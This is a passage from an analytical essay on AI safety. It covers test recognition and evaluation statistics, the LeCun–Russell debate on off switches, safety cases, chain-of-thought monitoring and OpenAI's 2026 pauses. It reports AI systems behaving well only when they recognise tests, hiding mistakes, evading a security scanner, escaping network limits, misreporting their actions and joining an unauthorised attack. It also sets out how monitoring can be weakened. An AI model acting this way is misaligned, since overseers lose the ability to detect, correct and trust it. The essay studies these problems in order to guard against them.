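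Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Those tests then provide no evidence about how it behaves otherwise, and only the unrecognised ones count. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the rule of three becomes

highest plausible failure rate = 3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

With 10,000 clean tests and *r* = 45.5%, only 5,450 tests count, and the limit for 10 million daily requests rises from 3,000 failures to about 5,500. If *r* reached 99%, only 100 tests would count, and the limit would be about 300,000 failures a day. This calculation is pessimistic because a model may behave well in a test it recognises for the same reasons it behaves well elsewhere. It also may not have considered that it was being tested until asked afterwards. But a developer who doesn't know *r*, or how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, cannot tell how many of the 10,000 clean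 results to count.

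## Whether trial and error can replace forethought

Tests miss things, so developers will discover some of a system's behaviour only after people start using it. Many engineers consider this normal. They release a system, see what goes wrong and correct the next version, which AI companies call iterative deployment. If this is enough for AI, developers can accept continued surprises and don't have to think hard about designs that don't exist yet.

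### The turbojet argument

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he responded to the fear that a superintelligent system will escape control as soon as someone turns it on. He compared this scenario to building the first transatlantic jet and sending a thousand people across the ocean in it without testing it. He said that nobody would be so stupid and that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning.

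LeCun added that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. Much of that expertise concerns the details of a particular machine. For example, a jet engine's casing has to contain the fragments if a blade snaps at full speed, and nobody could have designed such a casing before knowing the engine would have blades. He thinks AI safety is in the same position, because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet.

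He doesn't rely on refinement alone. In a 2025 talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he predicted that advanced systems would be safe by construction. His proposal works roughly like this:

1. The system contains a world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that would follow.
2. People give the system an objective, along with guardrails that its actions must respect.
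3. The system searches for a sequence of actions that, according to its world model, achieves the objective within the guardrails.
4. It carries out only a sequence that passes.

A language model's objective comes from the prompt, which Yann LeCun calls a very weak specification because its effect depends on how developers trained the model. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are safe by design and not by fine-tuning. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his warning that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which might be dangerous.

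LeCun's worry has limits, though. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* after the summer's incidents with rogue agents. He blamed those incidents on leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. For OpenAI's long-running model, leaky sandboxes are only half of the explanation, and the model's persistence is the other half.

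A guarantee by construction covers only what the system predicts. Suppose a kitchen robot has a guardrail against spilling hot oil on anyone. If its world model fails to register a toddler behind the counter, a plan can pass the check and still burn the child. Someone also has to write the guardrails, which brings back the problem of defining harm. LeCun told TIME that this resembles drafting laws for people and is easier than critics think, but in the 2025 talk he said it was "not a solved problem".

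Byrnes is more pessimistic in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In LeCun's design, the built-in part of the AI's objective is called the Intrinsic Cost. Byrnes argues that engineers who followed LeCun's vague ideas about it would probably get an AI motivated to deceive people and escape their control. He says nobody knows how to write an Intrinsic Cost that gives strong reason to expect a controllable system that can also do human-level research, and he encourages LeCun to work on this open problem.

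LeCun's guardrails also require forethought, since engineers would have to decide before building the machine what it must never do. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how much engineers must get right before the first powerful system runs.

Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed LeCun in 2025, objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, while AI has almost no regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance does need official approval, and that chatbots don't need it because their risk of major harm is small. But a year later, agents built on language models broke into Hugging Face.

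### Brilliant builders who forget to test

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the standard AI disaster stories are self-contradictory. In one of them, people tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam and it floods a town. Pinker argues that such stories assume people clever enough to design an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would misunderstand a simple request.

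In Pinker's view, AI is like any other technology, which engineers develop gradually, test before use and keep adjusting. He cites death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents, which have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. An earlier version of the essay, Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, borrows a remark from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. Pinker uses it to argue that safety is part of ordinary engineering. But civil engineers also calculate the loads before anyone drives across, which they can do because they have a good theory of bridges.

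The builders in these stories can be competent people who test for the wrong thing. OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on its GPT-4o update but released a sycophantic model because none of the checks measured sycophancy. Ariane 5's engineers were careful too. Such mistakes are much more believable than handing the universe to an untested AI, though so far they have done much less harm than that would.

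Pinker is largely right that a capable machine will understand what people mean. Current language models seldom take a request too literally, as a genie would. But he also argues in the same essay that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goal comes from somewhere else. If so, a machine could understand its makers' intentions perfectly and still do what its training had rewarded. Agents in the Hugging Face attack often recognised that it was outside their task and carried on anyway.

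Pinker advises against building a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer. That is sensible, but people can follow this advice only if they can recognise such a machine from its design.

### Fetching the coffee

Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, argued with LeCun on Facebook in 2019, in a thread reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. A human switches the robot off on the way with probability *q*, and the robot has a button that disables the human.

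- If the robot goes straight for the coffee, its expected reward is 1 − *q*.
- If it presses the button first, its expected reward is 1.

Pressing the button is therefore better for any *q* above zero, even one in a million. Russell stressed that this result requires only the goal of fetching the coffee, without any hatred, love of power or survival instinct.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is risky, since they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun objected that only a very stupid engineer would leave safeguards out of the objective, and compared it to building a car without brakes. Both objections change the sums. In this example, *q* is 1%:

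| Version of the problem | Going straight | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's original | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Zador: a 5% chance that the attack gets the robot stopped | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| LeCun: a penalty of 2 for pressing the button | 0.99 | −1.00 |

Either change makes the robot leave the human alone. But Zador's protection works only while attacking is riskier for the robot than being polite, and that could change as robots become more capable. LeCun's penalty covers only the button. A robot that can lock the door on its way out also gets an expected reward of 1, so the engineer needs another penalty for locking doors, and another for each new workaround. Zador suggested that a powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell replied that this is one of the things people are trying to avoid. Another participant, Richard Mallah,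 said there are too many such caveats to list, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

LeCun pointed out that a robot sent to fetch coffee loses its reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. But many useful jobs, such as running a power grid, never end, so a system doing one of them would keep that reason.

The toy problem shows the best strategy under certain assumptions, but not how often real training produces a machine that finds it. In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout complains that nobody in the thread noticed they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a system learns to seek power, given what people believe about the system's objective.

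LeCun also argued that people can update an objective when it causes trouble. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun called the episode unremarkable, since people had corrected the side effects after they appeared.

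LeCun then said he thought the two of them might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thus accepted that designers will be surprised, but he disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objective nobody can change.

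Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, accepted many of LeCun's points but argued that as agents become more powerful, they can exploit a faulty objective more easily and each fault does more harm, with little warning or time to react. Wiener had raised the same concern in 1960. Bengio also suspected that the two sides tolerated different levels of risk, and that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success. If failure means extinction, the remaining 0.1% amounts to about 8 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, not counting future generations.

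### Cheap to change or easy to judge

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time they do, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

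Leaded petrol illustrates the second half of the dilemma. Refiners began adding lead in the 1920s, and by the time the evidence of harm was overwhelming, the world's cars and refineries depended on it. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. The example fits the first half less well. Early knowledge was poor, but some public-health scientists warned about the lead from the start, and the industry had reasons to ignore them.

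Both sides of the AI dispute can cite Collingridge. LeCun says that no good design for superintelligence exists yet, which places it at the stage when a technology is easy to change but little is known about it. Critics can therefore say that this is the time to influence it, while LeCun can say that nobody knows how. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can detect early and correct easily, rather than trying to predict better. This advice favours trial and error, but people have to act on it before the errors occur.

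### One attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny that trial and error can work for superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Developers can experiment safely on systems that are too weak to overpower people.
2. At some point, a system will be strong enough to succeed if it tries.
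3. Whatever keeps it from trying has to work on that system the first time, although nobody could test it under those conditions.
4. If it fails, nobody will be in a position to correct the mistake.

They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they can't reach it after launch, and expert teams have lost probes to simple mistakes. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones.

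This is a stronger argument than the one LeCun compared to an untested jet. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for any amount of testing beforehand, but they object that all of it takes place on systems that couldn't have defeated humanity.

In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument by Yudkowsky. He agreed that people have to get the first critical attempt right, but argued that they can still learn something useful from earlier failures. Space engineers learn a lot on the ground, and most probes now work. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, objected that its argument depends on a sudden jump in ability but does little to defend that assumption.

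Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that could win a conflict with humans. The pace of progress affects how much that system resembles the one before it. If it is only slightly more capable, a method that worked on its predecessor has a reasonable chance of working again. If it is vastly more capable, or if being able to win changes how it behaves, the earlier success is much weaker evidence that the method will work. An agent that hides its aims until it can act on them would look harmless until then, and slow progress alone wouldn't expose it.

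### When trial and error works

Engineers can rely on trial and error when they can see failures, trace them to a cause, and correct the fault before the next system arrives. Each failure must also do limited harm and provide information about that next system.

| Condition | Airliners | The goblin habit | A system able to resist correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes, a crash is hard to miss | Yes, anyone could search for the word | Disputed, since it may conceal failures |
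| Traceable | Usually, from wreckage and flight recorders | Yes, but it took months | Disputed, since people can read only part of what happens inside |
| Limited in harm | Yes, usually to one aircraft | Yes, almost none | Disputed, and the most important of the five |
| Correctable before the next system | Yes, authorities can ground a fleet | Only partly, as GPT-5.5 was already in training | No, if its resistance succeeds |
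| Informative about the next system | Mostly, since designs change slowly | Partly | Disputed |

Aviation meets these conditions about as well as any technology, and its safety record is excellent. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of death per boarding fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that led to this improvement.

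The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how trial and error worked. A Comet broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its fleet, engineers made changes mainly to prevent fires, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up and killed 21. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as thousands of flights would, until the cabin burst from metal fatigue.

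De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin for fatigue before the aircraft entered service. But it used a section that it had already overloaded in a strength test, which had made the metal more resistant to fatigue, so the test overstated how long the cabins of passenger aircraft would last. After the first crash, engineers made corrections without having found the cause. Once they found it, manufacturers everywhere could use the lesson, because jetliners continued to have pressurised metal cabins for decades.

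A mature, regulated industry can still fail to correct a fault in time. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after its software, responding to false readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Airlines kept flying the model, and the same software contributed to a second crash in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The goblin habit was a nearly ideal case for trial and error, yet the correction came too late to keep it out of the next model. A harmful habit corrected just as slowly would have reached two products.

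People disagree about most of the table's entries for a system that can resist correction. LeCun argues mainly that harm would be limited and correction easy. In the Facebook thread, he said that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, that engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, which they can't do with people, and that a specialised machine built to stop a rogue one would always win, given similar computing power. He had suggested that last idea in a 2016 post marked as not really serious, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces. Russell called the proposal for armed guard robots terrifying. Bengio interpreted him as meaning that the guards could also have faulty objectives and would already have weapons.

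The evidence from real systems is mixed, but on harm and correction it mostly supports LeCun so far. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during the Hugging Face attack, and no system in the year's incidents defeated a determined attempt to shut it down. Wang's team repaired a misaligned model with about 200 examples. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a repaired model could still misbehave when a question resembled its harmful training data, so a correction may look more complete than it is.

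Trial and error requires failures to be visible, and this is the condition that recent models have weakened most. One of OpenAI's models wrote itself notes about hiding its mistakes, and Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often than its predecessor but mentioned them less. These results show that a developer can't treat the absence of visible failures as proof that there are none, as an airline nearly can with crashes, though neither result shows a hidden plan. People also did not always react to the failures they could see. OpenAI's staff saw its agents' messages weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

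Trial and error depends on one system's failures being informative about the next, as they were for turbojets, which improved for decades while remaining turbojets. This condition is a particular problem for LeCun, who thinks that language models will not lead to human-level AI and says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. If he is right, much of what developers are learning from the failures of language models may not carry over to the systems that matter most. He answers that the new kind of system will start at about the level of a rat or a cat, so engineers will have time to make it safe before it reaches human level. Early failures would then be informative about later systems, as long as the new systems do improve gradually and a method that works on a machine with a cat's abilities keeps working on one that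 can reason about its own off switch.

### Whether early thinking is idle

In the 2019 thread, LeCun said that debating the safety of autonomous intelligent machines is like arguing about the sex of angels until someone has the beginnings of a design for them. Russell replied that people can see the problem with giving a future system a fixed objective without knowing how the system will achieve it. The coffee calculation, for example, would be the same whether the robot was made of neural networks or clockwork.

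Muehlhauser quotes another of Russell's arguments, that a system will often push variables its objective leaves out to extreme values, as the delivery robot did with breakages. This argument doesn't depend on any particular design.

LeCun replied that essentially no AI at the time was autonomous. He said developers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task without reference to the objective, so it could not deviate spontaneously. That was a fair description of most systems in 2019, and a reminder that a general argument can be valid without applying to any existing system. It fits the agents of 2026 less well, since they work for days and find ways around obstacles without being shown how.

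General arguments can identify a danger, but they rarely supply a tested remedy, and early alignment theory, much of it written before language models, has a mixed record. The case for starting early therefore depends partly on how long a remedy takes to develop. Suppose it takes *L* years of useful work and that *D* years pass between the first credible design and the first dangerous system. If researchers start *E* years before the design exists, and a fraction *f* of that early work turns out to be relevant, they will be ready in time only if

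*f* × *E* + *D* ≥ *L*

If the remedy takes ten years and the design appears four years before the danger, people who wait for the design will finish six years late. To finish on time, they would have to start 12 years before the design if half of their early work turns out to be relevant, or 60 years before if only a tenth does. In the second case, it would make more sense to look for ways to lengthen the time between the design and the danger, or to do the later work faster. Hiring more people once the design exists would help, though not in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

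LeCun in effect assumes that *f* is close to zero and *D* is long, because he expects gradual progress. Russell thinks *f* is larger, and Bengio fears that *D* is short. Nobody has good estimates of either number. Starting early would waste some researchers' careers if LeCun is right, but waiting may leave people with a dangerous system and no remedy if Bengio is right. This difference favours some early work even if *f* is small, though not unlimited work, because the same researchers could be fixing systems that people already use.

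LeCun said a discussion would be worthwhile only once there was a hint of a design, with some visible path towards autonomous machines. He has since outlined such a design in the paper that Byrnes criticised, and Brown University reports that AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop his approach.

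## Planning for behaviour that cannot be foreseen

A shipbuilder who expects collisions at the bow can strengthen the bow. He can also divide the hull into watertight compartments, so that a hole anywhere floods only part of the ship, even if nobody predicted it. AI developers can likewise prepare for the failures they predict and limit the damage from failures in general, but only limiting the damage helps with behaviour that never occurred to them.

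Limiting damage still takes some foresight. The *Titanic* could float with its first four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened at least five. Its designers had to judge how much flooding to prepare for, even though they did not need to foresee the iceberg.

### Keeping an unknown failure small

The simplest measure is to restrict what a system can reach. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to give an agent only the access its task needs and to let it connect only to approved addresses. An agent that cannot reach a customer database cannot erase it, so operators do not need to predict what might lead it to try.

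The agencies also suggest planting "canaries", such as a fake password that no legitimate task would use. If an agent uses it, the operators know that the agent has gone out of bounds, even if they don't know how. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the practices draw on established methods for handling cybersecurity incidents.

Developers can also release a system in stages. OpenAI concluded from its trouble with the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so early use has to be limited and monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next. How much this helps depends on how common the failure is. Suppose that a company handles 1,000 requests a day in the first stage,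 100,000 in the second and 10 million in the third:

| How often the failure occurs | Failures a day, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 requests | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

Staged release gives little protection against rare failures, which matters most if a single one would be disastrous. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests will probably appear within days of a limited release, while it can do little harm, but one that occurs once in 10 million will probably go unseen until full release.

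Once a company has found a failure, it needs to be able to undo the change that caused it. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day because it had kept that version and controlled every copy. A company that has published a model's parameters cannot recall them. Even a company that controls every copy cannot undo everything an agent has done. By the time OpenAI closed its model's unauthorised post on GitHub, other contestants had already read it.

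Finally, a company can decide in advance what will make it stop. Deciding early helps because a team in the middle of an expensive training run has strong reasons to explain away a warning sign. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its conditions on what a model can do. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

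OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added a rule for individual alarms. If the company's monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before the rule existed, the staff on call had advised that the test that led to the Hugging Face attack could continue.

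OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says the company can halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. These times are short compared with the weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack, but they apply only after the monitor has detected something.

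### A short safety case

A safety case puts such measures into an argument that other people can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and in 2024 *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

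Here is a made-up one for an agent that repairs the software of an online shop:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On average, the agent will put a harmful change into the live shop less than once in five years. |
| Argument | The agent works on a copy of the software. A change reaches the live shop only if a human reviewer and an automatic monitor both pass it. |
| Evidence | The agent proposes 1,000 changes a year, and about 2% of them are harmful. In a trial with planted faults, the reviewer missed 5% and the monitor missed 10%. |
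| Assumption most likely to fail | The reviewer and the monitor miss different faults. |

If the reviewer's and the monitor's misses are independent, the expected number of harmful changes that get past both is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years, and the claim holds. If the monitor misses everything the reviewer misses, the number is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 a year, and the claim is false. Ariane 5's engineers made the mistake of assuming independence when they relied on two units running the same software.

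The shop can test the assumption by counting the planted faults that got past both checks. But planted faults may not resemble the agent's own mistakes. If the agent explains each change, and its training rewarded explanations that satisfied reviewers, one persuasive but wrong explanation could mislead both the reviewer and the monitor.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes two decisions that designers make before any such table. They draw a boundary between the system and its environment, and they state the conditions under which they claim the system is safe. For the shop, the boundary might enclose the agent, the copy, the reviewer and the monitor, and the conditions might be ordinary bug reports from staff.

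Long argues that it isn't clear how to apply this method to advanced AI, or whether it works there, because the designers immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. The Hugging Face attack suggests how a safety case can define the system too narrowly. A safety case for one ExploitGym agent would probably have treated the software-installation service as part of the agent's environment. Once hundreds of agents were using the service to organise themselves, the safety case needed to cover the whole group.

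### What the early theorists foresaw

If people could reliably predict the important failures, there would be less need to limit the damage. Early writers on AI safety predicted that machines would satisfy the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, and documented cases of specification gaming support them. But many of them pictured a programmer writing the goal by hand, or a machine taking an order too literally. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

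Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models count against this picture. He distinguished between a machine understanding human values, stating them on request, and acting on them. Barnett accepted that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand people's values. But he said they had expected it to be hard to get a statement of those values that sorts good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an ordinary person does. Soares, for example, had written in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

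GPT-4 already seemed to do much of this. It usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and followed what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett thought this showed more than understanding, because a machine that only understood people's values could still lie about them or stay silent. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should consider alignment somewhat easier than they had thought.

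The main reply is that a machine can know what people value without acting on it. Soares said that past writers had expected an AI to work out what people value by reading Wikipedia, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda that compares this to evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not start to hate contraceptives.

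Barnett had not claimed that GPT-4 cares about human values, so this reply does not refute his narrower point. But the same agenda weakens his account of the history. It described writing out people's full intentions for a machine as implausible, even for simple tasks, and proposed that machines learn values from data, as they learn to recognise cats. His criticism applies more to the fables than to the research plan. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger, however, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

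People also disagree about how good the statement of values has to be. Barnett thinks it should match ordinary human judgement, and that requiring much more is unreasonable. That seems right for a model that answers questions, but less convincing if developers use the model's verdicts as a training score, because a long search can find the unusual cases in which a usually reliable model is wrong.

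Restating his argument later, Barnett said that language models usually do what their users mean, so the old fear that AI would take instructions too literally was misguided for these models. He is right about everyday requests, but the Hugging Face attack showed the gap his critics had described between knowing what people want and acting on it. The early theorists identified a real danger but often misjudged how it would arise, so someone who had prepared in 2015 for badly worded commands would have been less ready for problems caused by badly designed training scores.

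### Reading the model's reasoning

OpenAI took a precaution against unknown failures when it built its first reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Pachocki explains that the company chose to reward the results of this reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself. A model punished for suspicious thoughts might learn to stop writing them down but still act on them. Training that rewards only the result gives the model no direct reason to hide anything in its chain of thought.

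OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly so that nobody would later feel pressure to make it presentable. A secondary reason was to keep competitors from training their own models on it. The company could make this decision without knowing what kind of misbehaviour its staff would later find in the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, recommends more work on the method but warns that it lets some misbehaviour through. Monitoring the reasoning also helped in practice, since the long-running model wrote openly that it was trying to get round a security scanner.

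By September 2026, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this monitoring less and less, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs and with the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so some of that pressure can reach the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
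- Improved pretraining lets them do much more without writing any reasoning down.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) had warned of similar threats ten months earlier, including indirect effects of training and a shift towards reasoning that isn't in words. OpenAI had also accidentally broken its own rule during some training by letting automated graders see reasoning they were not supposed to score. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

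The decision still looks like a good one. It let OpenAI observe behaviour in its models that it would otherwise have missed, at a time when it had no better method. Pachocki hopes to keep the method useful for longer by combining it with monitors that read a network's internal activity. Until something like that works, a safety case that depends on readable reasoning will weaken as models become more capable.

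### The pauses, and a promise withdrawn

A stopping condition is useful only if the company actually stops. OpenAI did so several times in 2026, as its August post and the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, describe:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models in its research clusters, for work that could run code or reach the internet through tools | The Hugging Face attack |
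| By mid-August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The attack, and signs that the coming Astra model might have critical hacking ability |
| September | Training of its most capable models | An agent got past the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot |
| September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on tests of alignment |

In August OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones.

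The first three pauses came after something had gone wrong or after a warning about a new ability. The September escape happened about a month after OpenAI announced stronger network isolation, so the new barriers still had a gap. By November the company had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. It now has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to test the barriers.

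Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of damage limitation, because OpenAI acted before releasing the model to the public. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. The model also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hopes to build later models on the same base.

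OpenAI chose to make all of these pauses, and a company that sets its own stopping conditions can also remove them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, AI companies' policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic had made such a pledge, but in February 2026 it dropped it in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

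A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may build the same dangerous system a few months later, and the pause will have protected nobody. But every competitor can make this argument, and if they all do, none will stop. The new condition also lets work continue when the race is closest, which is probably when hurried people make the most mistakes. And it depends on the company's judgement of its own lead, whereas the old pledge had settled the matter beforehand.

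By 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common standards, partly so that companies that take more precautions don't lose ground. Some voluntary restraint also continues. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### Safety cases before training

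In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the safety case earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

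The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of what the company's guidelines contain. Developers would clean up training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning, and store agents' records where nobody can alter them. A live monitor would pause a run before it did harm. The guidelines also provide for "pre-mortems", in which people argue in advance about how a run could go wrong, and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use by employees or customers.

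thezvi called this a good list but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was wary of relying on an enumeration of risks, which covers only what someone thought to enumerate. He also wanted an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even when a barrier prevented it. That would be a useful change, since a blocked attempt is a cheap warning about the next one.

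OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases. Governments have so far preferred advice to rules. The US practices are voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but that it does not seek to impose requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for early 2027.

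Altman and Brockman's proposal would require companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a threshold of ability. For the first threshold, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching the threshold. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

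### What caution costs

OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) points to longer release cycles, lower profit margins and a higher barrier to entry for new companies. That barrier could limit the field to the few firms that can afford the safeguards.

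False alarms are another drawback of monitoring. Suppose that agents run 10,000 sessions a day, 10 of which are harmful, and that a monitor flags 9 of those 10 but also 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. Staff who investigate 11 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alarms, and a rule to pause when in doubt will stop a lot of good work. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting them to interrupt less.

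Delay can also make people less safe. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. But he also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he does not conclude that the harms of caution outweigh its benefits.

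Barnett, by contrast, wrote in an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that his views make him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. LeCun's view that chatbots need no official approval rests on similar optimism. Their position is strongest for systems that can do only small and reversible harm, where a pause does more harm than the failures it prevents.

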